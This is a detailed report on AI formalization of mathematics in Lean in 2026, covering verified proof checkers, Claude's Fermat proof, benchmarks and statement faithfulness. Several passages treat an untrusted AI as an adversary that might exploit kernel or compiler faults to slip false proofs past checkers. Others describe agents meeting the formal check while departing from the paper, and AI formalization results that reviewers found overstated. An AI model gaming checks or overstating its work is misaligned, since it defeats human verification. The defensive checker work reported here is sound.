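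Paulson considers it unnecessary to store finished proofs for later checking, and compares it to towing a spare car in case of a breakdown. His alternative is about 50 years old. Robin Milner designed the programming language ML so that "theorem" could be a protected type of data. Only the kernel's rules of inference can create a theorem, so anything with that type must have been proved, even if the system has discarded the proof. Paulson knew of no instance in which an independent checker had caught an error that got past a proof assistant's kernel. In the Collatz case, the kernel accepted a false proof and the independent checker also failed to catch it.

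Paulson also objects that systems with stored proofs tend to put too much into the kernel. Lean's kernel has built-in rules for inductive types, including nested ones. Isabelle constructs such types from a few basic principles. For example, it can turn an inductive definition into an operation on sets and take the smallest set that the operation leaves unchanged. This is laborious, "like breaking rocks", but it takes place outside the kernel, so a mistake in it cannot lead to a contradiction. Paulson cites Bertrand Russell's remark that postulating what we want has the advantages of theft over honest toil. He thinks people who care most about soundness should use HOL Light, HOL4, or Candle, a verified version of HOL Light.

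De Moura's account of the Collatz bug appeared two days later. It does not mention Paulson, but it defends stored proofs while answering another proposal, to restrict metaprograms so that they could not send bad definitions to the kernel. De Moura calls this misguided. An attacker can bypass any such restriction by writing to Lean's stored files or altering memory, so the kernel has to reject bad input by itself, in its own process. A stored proof makes that separation possible because the user can check it separately from the author's code.

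This is a strong argument when the author is an untrusted AI system. In Milner's design, the kernel and the author's code normally run together, and the protection depends on ML's type system keeping them apart. Selsam's bug search also weakened Paulson's point about the spare car, because nanoda caught every bug the search found in the official kernel. But researchers were deliberately looking for those bugs, and nobody had used them to pass off a false theorem.

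Paulson's objection to the kernel's size has held up better. The Collatz bug was in machinery that he would keep out of the kernel, and de Moura does not defend its inclusion in his account. The Lean developers have since begun to simplify the kernel's logic, and Arthur Adjedj is working on simpler kernels.

### Checkers with a proof of their own

A search can find a false proof that two checkers both accept only if both checkers have a bug. The way to show that a checker has no bugs of a given kind is to prove it. Carneiro had been working for years on such a proof for lean4lean, but it did not yet cover inductive types. De Moura thinks trying to finish that part would have exposed the Collatz bug.

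On 30 July, the day of Paulson's post, Breitner asked Claude to build a checker somewhat like the ones Paulson recommends. It would justify every step inside a small proof system for set theory. After a few weeks it could handle a sizeable part of Mathlib, but justifying every step made it too slow, and he gave it up.

One by-product was Breitner's tool, which constructs any of Lean's inductive types from five basic ones and proves that the results obey the expected rules. Paulson had been unsure why type theories like Lean's could not do this, and guessed that the reason was technical. The tool shows that Lean can do it, at least as a separate step before checking.

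He then took a different approach, which led to con-leche. De Moura (2026) describes it in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* as the first kernel written in Lean and proven consistent. Claude wrote both the program and the proof under Breitner's close supervision, and con-leche became part of Lean in October. Despite the extra guarantee, it checks Mathlib with about 31% fewer instructions than the official kernel and can finish in about 100 seconds on eight threads.

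Con-leche is "proven consistent" in the sense that there is a proof that every environment it accepts has a model in set theory. An environment is the collection of definitions and theorems that a proof uses. A model assigns a set to each type and a member of that set to each object of the type, in a way that respects all of Lean's rules. A proof is an object of its statement's type, so the model assigns it a member of the statement's set. The set for `False` is empty, so con-leche can never accept a proof of `False`. This rules out the whole class of programming mistakes that the Collatz bug belonged to, including those nobody has found yet.

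The guarantee still assumes that the set theory used for the model is consistent, which mathematicians cannot prove without assuming something stronger. The official Lean kernel checked the proof about con-leche, so a reader also has to trust that kernel, but only for this one proof, which Breitner supervised, and not for every proof that an unknown AI system submits. Relying on the official kernel here looks circular after the bugs found in it over the summer, though other kernels can recheck the proof.

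The proof is also about con-leche's source code, not the compiled program that runs on a computer. A bug in Lean's compiler, or in the runtime and its library for very large numbers, could still make that program accept a bad proof. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into a Rust program called con-ron. He then used Aeneas, a tool for verifying Rust code in Lean, to prove that con-ron follows the same checking algorithm. This second proof depends on Aeneas correctly representing what the Rust code does.

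Con-leche and con-ron deliberately share a checking algorithm, which is reasonable only because the algorithm has been proved correct. The remaining bugs are most likely in the compilers and runtimes, which differ between the two programs. To pass both checkers, a false proof would have to exploit one fault in Lean's tools and another in Rust's. An AI system could search for such a pair of faults, as in the example with two checkers, but it could no longer exploit mistakes in the algorithm itself.

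The `lake check` command in Lean 4.35.0 exports a project and rechecks it inside a sandbox. With `--paranoid`, it runs the official kernel, nanoda, lean4lean, con-leche and con-ron, plus a version of the official kernel designed to stop when its memory is corrupted instead of giving a wrong answer. In November, people used con-leche to check the AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis. By December, Lean's public collection of checkers had 36 entries. Breitner had also heard rumours by then that AI had completed the missing theory for lean4lean, but nobody had published it. That proof would be valuable because lean4lean's code closely follows the official kernel's.

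The size of AI-written projects is now a problem for all these checkers. One repository has more than 50 million lines, over 20 times as many as Mathlib, and people are proposing libraries of over a billion. At its speed on Mathlib, con-leche would take about 11 hours to check a billion lines. External checkers cannot yet recheck only what has changed, so it would have to start again after every edit. De Moura says the current approach does not scale to such projects, and the Lean FRO is working on more compact export files and incremental checking.

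## Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, and how teams of agents work, September 2026

On 4 September 2026, Anthropic published a complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which dozens of agents running its model Claude had written in 11 days in August. Kevin Buzzard had said a year earlier that he would be elated if an AI company overtook his own project to formalize the theorem. When a stranger emailed him the news, he took the sender for a crank, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. In his post, Xena's *FLT* (2026), he congratulates Anthropic and notes that this was the last theorem left on Freek Wiedijk's 20-year-old list of 100 formalization challenges.

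Tianyi Peng, who works at Anthropic and has a research group at Columbia University, set out to see whether Claude could make progress on the theorem. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, people wrote the one-line statement of the goal and no other Lean or mathematics. They also offered encouragement and occasional remarks on priorities, such as "push [the] Mazur [theorem] to be done soon".

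The agents built on existing work, though. They had Mathlib and a proof to follow, and they adapted 106 files from Buzzard's project and from an earlier formalization that covered only certain exponents.

### The proof Claude followed

Fermat dealt with exponent 4 and Euler with exponent 3, which leaves the primes p ≥ 5. Suppose that aᵖ + bᵖ = cᵖ for one of them. Claude's proof derives a contradiction in the way Andrew Wiles and Richard Taylor did in 1995, following a simplified exposition by Henri Darmon, Fred Diamond and Taylor. It uses the supposed solution to define a curve, y² = x(x − aᵖ)(x + bᵖ), called the Frey curve. There is a way to add points on such a curve, and a p-torsion point is one that gives zero when p copies of it are added together. The argument then has four parts:

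1. Barry Mazur's work implies that the p-torsion points form an indivisible whole. The symmetries of the algebraic numbers shuffle these points, and no smaller group of them, except zero alone, stays together under every shuffle.
2. Wiles's argument shows that the curve is modular, which means that some modular form records how many points the curve has modulo each prime, with a few exceptions. The argument starts from the 3-torsion points, for which the Langlands–Tunnell theorem supplies a modular form, and switches to the 5-torsion points where necessary. A step called modularity lifting extends the result to the whole curve.
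3. Ken Ribet's theorem finds another modular form that matches the p-torsion points and has level 2. (The level is a whole number, and forms of lower level have more symmetry.)
4. No form of the required kind has level 2, so the solution cannot exist.

The agents finished the Mazur part on the evening of the fifth day, though their shared plan that morning had still allowed one to three weeks for it. A few hours later, after a remark from a human reviewer, an agent had to reread the finished statements to work out which of Mazur's arguments the team had followed. The parts due to Ribet and Wiles stayed unfinished until the end. At 10 p.m. on 17 August, an agent proved the last open statement, and within seconds everything that depended on it counted as proved, including Fermat's Last Theorem.

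Claude proved the theorems of Mazur, Ribet and the others only in the special cases that the argument needs. Buzzard's project follows a more modern route that avoids Ribet's theorem and the Langlands–Tunnell theorem, so although Claude finished first, it did not complete the proof that Buzzard is formalizing.

### Lines, theorems and tokens

The agents proved about 30,300 theorems, and the final proof uses about 29,500 of them. It has 13 million lines, or about 440 per theorem, so most of these theorems take many steps to prove. Their proofs contain another 533,000 smaller lemmas, about 18 per theorem. Excluding about 2.5 million lines of automatically generated boilerplate, the average theorem or lemma is about 19 lines long.

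The run used about six billion output tokens (the word fragments that a language model produces), or about 460 for each line of Lean. If writing out a line takes about 20 tokens, fewer than one token in 20 ended up in the proof, and the rest went on reasoning, planning, reviewing and failed attempts. The final proof uses 97% of the theorems the agents proved, but that figure leaves out everything Lean rejected.

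Anthropic used an internal model that it compares to Claude Fable 5.1. The Next Web estimates that the project's six billion output tokens would cost $300,000 at Fable 5.1's list price, or about $10 per theorem. It notes that a company pays less than list price to run its own model. However, the estimate also leaves out input tokens, which agents use in large numbers when they reread files and error messages.

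Buzzard had expected to need more than a million lines. The actual line count exaggerates the amount of mathematics. In an assessment that Anthropic published, Claude reported that about two in five theorem statements in the proof files repeat another word for word, and that one basic lemma appears in more than 300 files.

### Why the first attempts failed

Claude's first attempts at the theorem went well for a while. Then, according to Anthropic, the agents lost track of the project's state and stopped collaborating effectively. DAPLab (2026), a laboratory at Columbia, adds that the agents duplicated one another's work.

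The agents succeeded after Anthropic moved them to Prove2Me, a platform that Peng's group at Columbia had built with collaborators. *Prove2Me* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) explains why the obvious alternative, having many agents fill in the `sorry` placeholders in a shared set of files, works badly. Whenever an agent changes a lemma, Lean has to recompile every file that depends on it, and agents working in the same file get in each other's way. A project can instead have agents submit changes to a central reviewer, as Meta did for its textbooks, but then the agents have to queue.

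The Next Web overstates the case when it concludes that the platform was the only thing that changed between failure and success. Anthropic also describes a new program for running the agents, and code from the failed attempts supplied about 7% of the final proof's lines, not counting boilerplate. That is roughly 700,000 lines, several times the size of the sphere-packing formalization. Nobody has run the same model with and without Prove2Me from the same starting point. Still, losing track of the project is the sort of problem a shared record should solve.

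### Statements stored apart from proofs

On Prove2Me, a theorem's statement and its proof are separate files. Nobody can edit a statement once it is published, and a proof may use any published statement, even one that nobody has proved yet. Chen and colleagues call a proof that relies on other published statements a proof-sketch.

Their example is the sensitivity conjecture, which Hao Huang proved in 2019. The theorem says that if you pick more than half of the corners of an n-dimensional cube, at least one picked corner has at least √n picked neighbours. On a square, where n = 2, any three corners include one that neighbours the other two.

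Huang's proof uses a table of numbers, or matrix, with one row and one column for each corner. The entry is 1 or −1 when two corners are neighbours and 0 otherwise. The proof needs three lemmas about the eigenvalues of this matrix, the factors by which it stretches certain directions:

- With Huang's choice of signs, half of the 2ⁿ eigenvalues are √n and the other half are −√n.
- Suppose that we keep only the rows and columns of m picked corners. By Cauchy's interlace theorem, the largest eigenvalue of the smaller matrix is at least as big as number 2ⁿ − m + 1 on the full matrix's list, counted from the top. If m is more than half of 2ⁿ, that position is in the top half of the list, so the eigenvalue there is √n.
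- The largest eigenvalue of the smaller matrix is at most the largest number of picked neighbours that any picked corner has.

So some picked corner has at least √n picked neighbours. An agent can write this argument in Lean as a proof-sketch before anyone has proved the lemmas. Another agent can then prove Cauchy's theorem without knowing anything about cubes. Once all the lemmas have proofs, the platform automatically marks the main theorem as proved.

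The Liquid Tensor Experiment divided its work in a similar way, with `sorry` standing in for missing proofs. Prove2Me's separate files make this practical for many more contributors. Replacing a proof does not force Lean to recompile anything else, since other proofs use only the statement. Agents can also rely on a statement because no one will change it. If it is false, someone can submit a disproof. During work on the sensitivity conjecture, one agent disproved a lemma that another had proposed. The first agent then published a new version with the missing boundary condition.

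Each statement also has a description in ordinary language, which agents can search before they prove something new. But the search covers only published statements, so the smaller lemmas inside a proof file are not available to other agents. This helps explain why the Fermat proof contains so much repetition.

### The working method

The Fermat run, other Prove2Me projects and the method that Scott Armstrong published in October differ in their tools but have most of these steps in common:

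1. Choose the sources. It helps to have several accounts of a theorem, because the shortest proof on paper may not be the easiest to formalize.
2. Build a dependency graph. The agents start from the goal, write down statements that would imply it, and repeat this for each new statement until they reach results in Mathlib.
3. Write the most important statements in Lean and freeze them.
4. Check that each statement is true and means what it should before anyone tries to prove it.
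5. Assign open statements to agents, which work in parallel. People may set priorities.
6. Search for existing results that would help.
7. Write a proof, compile it and revise it until Lean accepts it. If the statement is too hard, break it into smaller ones and add them to the graph.
8. Rebuild the whole project from its source files and run the final check, usually with the comparator and an external checker.

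On Prove2Me, the person who proposes a project must normally confirm the goal, its definitions and the main lemmas one by one. Some proposers cannot read Lean, so an AI agent that has not seen the original paper translates each formal statement back into ordinary mathematics. The proposer then compares the translation with the original.

In the Fermat run, the agents did nearly all of this checking themselves, and they made mistakes. About an hour and a half before the end, one agent realized that it had approved a false lemma. Another agent had objected to the lemma, and the first rechecked its reasoning and decided to post a correction. Its original argument had cancelled multiplication by r from both sides of an equation, which is not always valid. On a clock, for example, doubling 1 and doubling 7 both give 2, and the objects in the lemma can behave the same way.

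Lean would never have accepted a proof of that lemma, so the mistake could not have made the final theorem false. But agents could have wasted hours trying to prove the lemma, or built proof-sketches that relied on it.

### Checking the Fermat proof

People on the team were excited when Prove2Me marked the theorem as proved, but a Claude agent told them to describe it as "proved on prove2me, pending the independent re-check". Prove2Me checks each proof separately, against only the statements that the proof uses. If two proofs each assumed the other's theorem, both could pass even though together they would prove nothing, so somebody had to check that the dependency graph contained no such circles.

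The team recompiled all 29,511 theorems outside the platform the next morning, and a day later built them as a single Lean project. That build fails if the proof contains `sorry` or depends on any axiom beyond Lean's three standard ones. It also derives Mathlib's statement of Fermat's Last Theorem from Claude's. The comparator then confirmed the statement and axioms, and replayed the whole proof through Lean's kernel. The external checker nanoda also accepted the proof, after small changes to make it faster.

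Buzzard compiled the code himself and ran the standard checking tool. He counted 13.4 million lines, which took nearly 20 times as long to compile as Mathlib on a 96-core machine. He also looked for cheating. Only code that did something other than state definitions and proofs in the usual way could exploit the kernel bugs of July, so he asked an AI agent to find every such line. It found about 100, which defined a convenient tactic. Buzzard concluded that a hack was extremely unlikely, partly because the code plainly develops the mathematics that the proof needs.

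A reader can know what the 13 million lines prove without reading them. *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?* (Asher, 2026) quotes the final statement, which involves only whole numbers, addition and powers. The statement uses none of the definitions that Claude wrote, so a bad definition could not have changed what the theorem says. But someone who wanted to use Claude's version of Ribet's theorem would have to read much more.

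Buzzard had already put the odds that Wiles's proof was correct at 99.9%, and said the formalization added nothing to the mathematics. He was much more impressed that agents could work through thousands of pages of literature, and he expects people to begin formalizing new research as it appears.

The code is not fit for Mathlib. More than 900 of its files exceed the library's length limit, and it has no comments, because Anthropic removed the agents' notes before publishing it. It is also hard to maintain. Moving it from Lean 4.30 to 4.33 later required changes to 7,620 proof files, 5,672 of which needed individual repairs. Tidier code would still need human review, because Mathlib does not accept AI reviews, and about 3,000 other contributions were already open. Buzzard still has work to do, because his grant commits him to adding basic number theory to Mathlib and creating a document that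 lets people explore the modern proof.

### The same method on ordinary subscriptions

Armstrong published his method because people did not believe him when he said autoformalization was easy. In two or three weeks, he and his collaborators had formalized several major results about fluids and some of his own papers. One result, which took the agents about 48 hours, was the Caffarelli–Kohn–Nirenberg theorem about the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. Nobody had known whether a smooth flow could develop points where its speed becomes infinite. The theorem shows that if such points exist, they cannot fill even a short piece of a curve in space and time together.

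Armstrong recommends a $200 subscription to Claude or ChatGPT, ideally both. He puts the relevant papers in a folder and has one agent, running Claude Opus 5.5, manage the others. If there are several proofs, the managing agent first has GPT-6 Astra look for the one best suited to formalization and another agent audit the choice. A cheaper model writes up the result as a blueprint. The managing agent then builds the dependency graph and runs up to 12 other agents, most of them on cheap models.

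The chosen prompts are only a paragraph each, and Armstrong has also published the much longer instruction files that the agents read. Other groups have completed large projects with even less computing power:

| Project | Lines of Lean | Time | Resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fermat's Last Theorem | 13 million | 11 days | dozens of agents, about $300,000 of output tokens at list price |
| Caffarelli–Kohn–Nirenberg theorem | 414,000 | about 48 hours | several subscriptions and a server |
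| Armstrong's 145-page paper | 270,000 | about 36 hours | several subscriptions and a server |
| *Bandit Algorithms*, a textbook | 151,000 | 13 days | six agents on two subscriptions |
| *Introduction to Linear Optimization*, a textbook | 17,000 | 7 days | four agents on one subscription |

Armstrong's agents wrote about 8,000 lines an hour, a sixth of the rate in the Fermat run. The two textbook projects used Prove2Me. Chen and colleagues compare them with Meta's combinatorics textbook, which came out slightly shorter than *Bandit Algorithms* and cost an estimated $100,000. The comparison favors Prove2Me because it sets flat subscription fees against metered prices and because Meta used an older model. But it does show that a large formalization no longer requires a large company. In another small experiment, Anthropic researchers with three personal subscriptions took three days to formalize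 Vinogradov's theorem, that every large enough odd number is a sum of three primes.

### Where agents still fail

Lists of finished projects leave out the failures. The benchmark AutoformBench gives a better idea of them because every model had to attempt the same 341 tasks. For each task, Arnal, Rammal and colleagues gave the model the textbook's proof and a budget of up to $200. An agent that gave up before spending a tenth of its budget normally received a message saying it had not worked hard enough. The comparator and nanoda checked the results.

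| Model | Tasks solved, out of 341 |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 281 (82%) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 211 (62%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 201 (59%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 181 (53%) |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 180 (53%) |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 179 (52%) |
| Kimi K3 | 165 (48%) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 152 (45%) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 150 (44%) |

All nine models solved 129 of the tasks, and 59 tasks went unsolved. Astra missed only one task that another model solved, so the weaker models did not have special skills that made up for their lower scores.

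The hard tasks were usually those that needed a lot of groundwork. The tasks that few models solved tended to need the longest solutions. Astra introduced new definitions in 73% of its solutions, and 94% of the code its proofs relied on was in supporting definitions and lemmas rather than in the proofs of the target statements. Astra solved all 25 tasks in high-dimensional statistics, and even the weakest model solved 21 of them. Astra solved only 11 of the 27 tasks from a course on elliptic curves. It solved all 13 tasks on tensor categories, an abstract part of algebra, while no other model solved more than five.

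Agents also depend heavily on Lean's error messages. On the 230 tasks with a single proof to fill in, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 163 when it could test and revise its work, but only six when it had one attempt. Taking away the textbook made little difference. Claude Opus 5 solved 204 tasks with the book and 200 without it, probably because it already knew the standard proofs. A model formalizing new research would know less of the material already, so having the paper should matter more.

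These limits are changing quickly. The best score among models released by the end of May was 150. By the end of July it was 211, and in early September Astra raised it to 281. Failed attempts are still expensive, accounting for 62% of the evaluation's total cost of $125,606.

The public leaderboard lean-eval, run by Lean, shows what specialized systems can do when their developers choose what to submit. In late November, Axiom Math's prover ranked first with 264 problems solved. They included the three-dimensional Kakeya conjecture, about sets that contain a line segment in every direction, and the theorem that the boundary of the Mandelbrot set has dimension 2. The ranking does not show how much each solution cost or how many attempts failed.

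One of the problems Axiom's prover solved tests whether a system can write definitions. The system has to define the Jacobian of a curve, a geometric object whose points can be added and which is also used in the Fermat proof. It then has to prove the properties that characterize a Jacobian, so an empty or oversimplified definition would fail, but few projects have such a ready-made test for every new definition.

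### Easy for whom?

Armstrong is an expert in the field he was formalizing and wrote some of the papers himself, so he could judge whether the agents had picked a sensible proof and frozen the right statements. He also had a server with many processors. A dozen agents compiling Lean at once can overwhelm an ordinary computer.

Mathematicians with less experience can now do much of this too. When Liehr and colleagues began formalizing their papers in February and March, they had to design special workflows. By November, they found these largely unnecessary and published a basic set of prompts for any paper under 150 pages that relies only on Mathlib and results proved in the paper. But they still insist that authors learn to read Lean statements. They trained their own group with a game in which an AI system wrote two translations of a theorem, one with a subtle error, and people had to find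 it.

Someone who knows neither Lean nor the mathematics can contribute a proof on Prove2Me by having an agent work on an open statement, because Lean will reject any proof that is invalid. They cannot safely start their own project, because they couldn't tell whether its goal was the right theorem. The translations back into ordinary language help a mathematician who cannot read Lean, but not someone who couldn't understand the original paper.

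## Whether the formal statement says what the paper says, September to October 2026

By the autumn of 2026, several independent checkers could reject a bad proof, but no program could reliably recognise a bad statement. Kevin Buzzard illustrates the problem on Xena with a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem, equivalent to this one:

```lean
def FermatClaim : Prop :=
  ∀ x y z n : ℕ, 2 < n → x^n + y^n ≠ z^n
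```

This is a statement without a proof, and Lean compiles it. In words: if x, y, z and n are natural numbers and n is greater than 2, then xⁿ + yⁿ is different from zⁿ. Many mathematicians start the natural numbers at 1, and for them this is Fermat's Last Theorem. But Lean's natural numbers, written ℕ, include 0. Since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, the statement is false, and a short proof of its opposite confirms this:

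```lean
example : ¬ FermatClaim :=
  fun h => h 0 0 0 3 (by norm_num) (by norm_num)
```

People tend to notice a mistake like this because nobody can prove the false statement. Leaving out a condition (here, that x, y and z are positive) makes a theorem stronger, so if Lean accepts a proof, the intended theorem follows. Weakening a theorem is more dangerous. Suppose an agent had added the condition that n is a multiple of 4. Fermat proved that case, and Mathlib already contains it. The agent would have an accepted proof almost immediately, and a careless reader might think it had proved the whole theorem.

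Anyone who knows a little Lean can check a two-line statement that uses only Mathlib's definitions. Other statements take far more reading because they depend on thousands of lines of definitions, and a mistake in any of them could change the theorem. Buzzard mentions a proposed Lean version of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, that depends on more than 10,000 lines of new code because Mathlib lacks the necessary definitions. The classification of finite simple groups also needs thousands of lines of definitions.

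### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof

One of the $1 million Millennium Prize Problems was whether a smooth flow obeying the Navier–Stokes equations can "blow up", or reach infinite speed in a finite time. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI agents had proved that it can. The theorem allows forcing, which is an external force on the fluid.

According to OpenAI's account, quoted by Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, the company began the effort on 1 September after hearing rumours that two of the prize problems had been solved. The agents took about 88 hours to produce a proof, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 to formalize and verify it in Lean. Quanta Magazine puts the number of agents at 10,000. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI took up the problem after learning of a method that he and Levent Alpöge were using on a related one. OpenAI denied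 this. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*, the company has since released the paper and the Lean code, and says it will not claim the prize.

Scientific American wrote that certification in Lean "all but guarantees" the proof's correctness. That claim is reasonable for the formal proof if the formal statement is right, but in October Bastounis and colleagues argued that it does not hold for the paper.

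They distinguish proving a fixed formal statement from translating an entire text, including every definition, lemma and proof, without changing the meaning. Lean checks only whether an agent has proved the formal statement, and the agent's usual loop doesn't reward it for following the paper. If a step in the paper is wrong, the agent has to depart from the paper to succeed.

### Two departures from the paper

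To find such departures, Bastounis and colleagues pointed GPT-6 Astra to particular passages in the Navier–Stokes paper and asked it to find discrepancies with the Lean code. It answered in about three minutes each time. They then traced the arguments through the code themselves, work they describe as delicate and very time-consuming.

One difference between the paper and the Lean version is in a lemma about the equation Nφ = F. F is a known smooth function of two variables that repeats with period 1 in each, N is a derivative in a fixed direction, and φ is the unknown. The paper bounds φ and its first m derivatives by the size of F and its first m + 4 derivatives, while the closest Lean theorem uses the first m + 5.

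Both proofs split F into waves, one for each pair of whole numbers k = (k₁, k₂). Solving the equation means dividing each wave by a number proportional to (√2 − 1)k₁ + k₂. That number can be nearly zero, so the division can enlarge a wave by a factor of up to about 1 + |k|. Each bounded derivative of F guarantees that the waves are smaller by about the same factor. With four spare derivatives and one factor lost to the division, the waves shrink like 1/(1 + |k|)³. Roughly r of the pairs lie at a distance of about r from the origin, so the total behaves like the sum of r · 1/r³ = 1/r², which is finite. The Lean proof sums 1/(1 + |k|)⁴ instead, so it needs one more derivative.

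The paper's argument for this bound works, given its estimate for the division. The Lean version is also correct but weaker, and it was evidently strong enough for the rest of the formal proof.

The other departure is in a proof that two solutions of the same problem must be identical. The proof takes the difference w between their velocities, looks at it inside a ball of radius about R, and has to limit the effect of pressure near the ball's edge. The bounds are:

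- Paper: (C/R) · [(B + 1) · B^(1/2) + R^(−3/4) · B^(3/4)]
- Lean: C · [(B^(1/2) + 1) · (A/R + 1/R²) + R^(−7/4) · B^(3/4)]

B measures how large w is in the ball, A measures how quickly w varies there, and C is a constant that does not depend on R. The last terms of the two bounds agree, but A appears only in Lean's bound, because the proofs use different methods. The paper cites a theorem about the Riesz transform, an operation that helps recover the pressure from the velocity. An agent that has to prove everything it uses has good reason to look for an easier method. The Lean proof instead uses an easier fact about the same operation, but this introduces a derivative of w.

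### What the mismatch changes

Neither departure casts doubt on the formal theorem. Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code proves it, and they do not claim to have found an error in the paper. Both of their examples come from the proof, not from the statement of blow-up. If blow-up is stated correctly in Lean, then it happens, regardless of the argument in the paper.

The Lean proof doesn't support the paper's proof where the two differ. Readers can't cite it as evidence for the lemma with m + 4 derivatives, and those who want to learn OpenAI's method from the paper have to check the argument as they would for any other paper. This matters because mathematicians often value the method more than the result. OpenAI describes the code as formalizing "the results presented in" its papers, which doesn't imply that the proofs are the same.

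Bastounis and colleagues go further and say that autoformalization may give no confidence at all in a written argument. That is true in the worst case, where the agent ignores the paper. The formal Navier–Stokes proof stayed close enough to the paper for them to pair up individual lemmas. Where a lemma and its proof match, Lean's check also supports the written version, but readers benefit only if someone has worked out which ones match.

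Bastounis and colleagues object to translating the Lean proof back into English as a remedy, because someone would have to check that translation, which is just as hard. Still, an author could publish the translation in place of the original paper. If it contained a mistake, readers could look up the correct step in the formal proof, whereas a mistake in the original paper may have no correct counterpart.

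Translating whole texts is harder, as Meta's library of 26 textbooks suggests. The experts who inspected one book agreed with Meta's AI judges, but Bastounis and colleagues quote Lean users who looked at other parts of the library and were much less impressed. Meta reported that its agents had formalized 56% of the target statements in one book, but Jack McCarthy could not find one without a fatal error. Brian Nugent found that in the algebraic geometry book, supposedly about 60% done, the agents had formalized exactly the parts that were already in Mathlib.

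### A theorem about what no translator can do

Bastounis and colleagues also prove an impossibility theorem, which they summarise by saying that faithful autoformalization is harder than any computational problem. Their argument starts from an imaginary textbook whose author picks a polynomial p with whole-number coefficients and defines N as the smallest natural number n for which p(n, x₁, …, x₉) = 0 has no solution in natural numbers. The author then sets r = 1/(N + 1) and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1.

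If N exists, the remark is simple algebra. But if the equation has a solution for every n, N does not exist and r is meaningless, so a faithful translator would have to refuse to translate the remark. The translator therefore needs to know whether the equation has no solution for some n, and confirming this for even one n could mean searching forever. The theorem shows that no program can decide, for every polynomial, whether N exists. This holds even for a program given the answers to the halting problem, the question of whether a given program ever stops, which no program can answer in general. More complicated definitions of the same kind can place the task arbitrarily high on a standard scale of unsolvable problems.

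Compiling the code does not reveal the problem either, because Lean's functions return a default value where ordinary mathematics leaves them undefined. This is a shortened version of the example in the paper, using the equation x₁ + x₂ = n:

```lean
def Good (n : ℕ) : Prop := ∀ x₁ x₂ : ℕ, x₁ + x₂ ≠ n

noncomputable def N : ℕ := sInf {n | Good n}
noncomputable def r : ℚ := 1 / (N + 1)

theorem square : (r + 1)^2 = r^2 + 2*r + 1 := by ring
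```

The function `sInf` returns the smallest member of a set of natural numbers. If the set is empty, it returns 0, a default that Lean users call a junk value. The set here is empty because x₁ = n and x₂ = 0 is always a solution, so Lean sets N = 0 and r = 1 and accepts the theorem.

This is a good example of a mistranslation, but the theorem has little bearing on ordinary papers. It rules out a program that handles every polynomial, but it doesn't rule out one that handles every paper people are likely to write. Similarly, no program can decide the truth of every statement about whole numbers, but AI systems regularly prove new ones.

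The theorem also assumes that the translator must always either translate or declare that no translation is possible. A more cautious program could decline whenever it is unsure. It would translate the definition of N only after proving in Lean that some n qualifies, and otherwise ask the author for a proof. An author who writes "the smallest n such that" usually knows why such an n exists. This program would never make this kind of mistake, though it would sometimes decline a good definition.

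The textbook's meaning is clear, although Bastounis and colleagues call the problem ambiguity. The translator lacks a mathematical fact, which a human translator may not know either. In real papers, more often the author knows what a sentence means but the text leaves it open. For those cases, it is more useful to know how often translations go wrong in practice.

### The 722 papers of October

On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 papers on 372 open problems, written by an unreleased model. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Each of the ten results in an earlier release, in August, had come with a Lean proof, as noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* reports. For the October papers, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* promised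 Lean code for "many of the proofs", with more to follow.

Published counts of how many papers came with Lean code differ. Four days after the release, *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) put the share with a complete Lean certificate at 42%. In November, Buzzard wrote that around 45% of the papers came with some Lean code, but he also referred to 290 theorems with code, which would be 40% of 722.

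The figures probably differ mostly because people were counting different things. Leech and colleagues' 42% is probably a share of the papers, which would be about 303. They give it just after two figures about the 372 problems, but 42% of those would be only about 156, far short of Buzzard's 290. Buzzard's 45% would be about 325 papers, and the increase could reflect code that OpenAI added in the meantime. The number of theorems may be lower because several papers can belong to one result. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a list of the results in computer science and nearby fields, sorts 73 papers on theoretical computer science into 40 families and marks Lean code by family, so one mark can cover several papers.

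For about 38 of the 290 theorems, according to Xena, the Lean code does not state the paper's main theorem. One of the papers contains a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is Corollary 5.4 of the paper, not the conjecture. Buzzard calls that corollary an impressive achievement in itself. On Mastodon, theHigherGeometer (2026) suspected that the code for OpenAI's paper on the homotopy hypothesis, which relates shapes to a kind of higher-dimensional algebra, also does not state the paper's main theorem.

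OpenAI never said that the code proved every main theorem, and Buzzard has the impression that OpenAI published before some of the formalizations were finished. Without the unfinished ones, about 252 theorems remain. If each belongs to a different paper, about 35% of the papers have Lean code that at least states the main result.

Readers can discover a missing main theorem by comparing the paper's headline result with the formal one, but an extra condition inside a definition is harder to spot. When Leech and colleagues wrote their review, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. A month later, many of the papers still had not been through all the tests that Buzzard recommends, though he had no reason to expect failures.

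OpenAI has withdrawn three of the papers because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code. This is consistent with Lean catching such errors, but three withdrawals among roughly 400 papers without code are too few to measure how much Lean helps.

Some of the most important results are also the easiest to audit. One 199-page paper proves that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Earlier work had excluded zeros only from a region that narrows as the imaginary part grows, like the one in the proof of the strong prime number theorem. Leech and colleagues note that the formal statement is nine lines long and uses Mathlib's own definition of the zeta function. A mathematician can compare the statement with the paper's claim in a few minutes.

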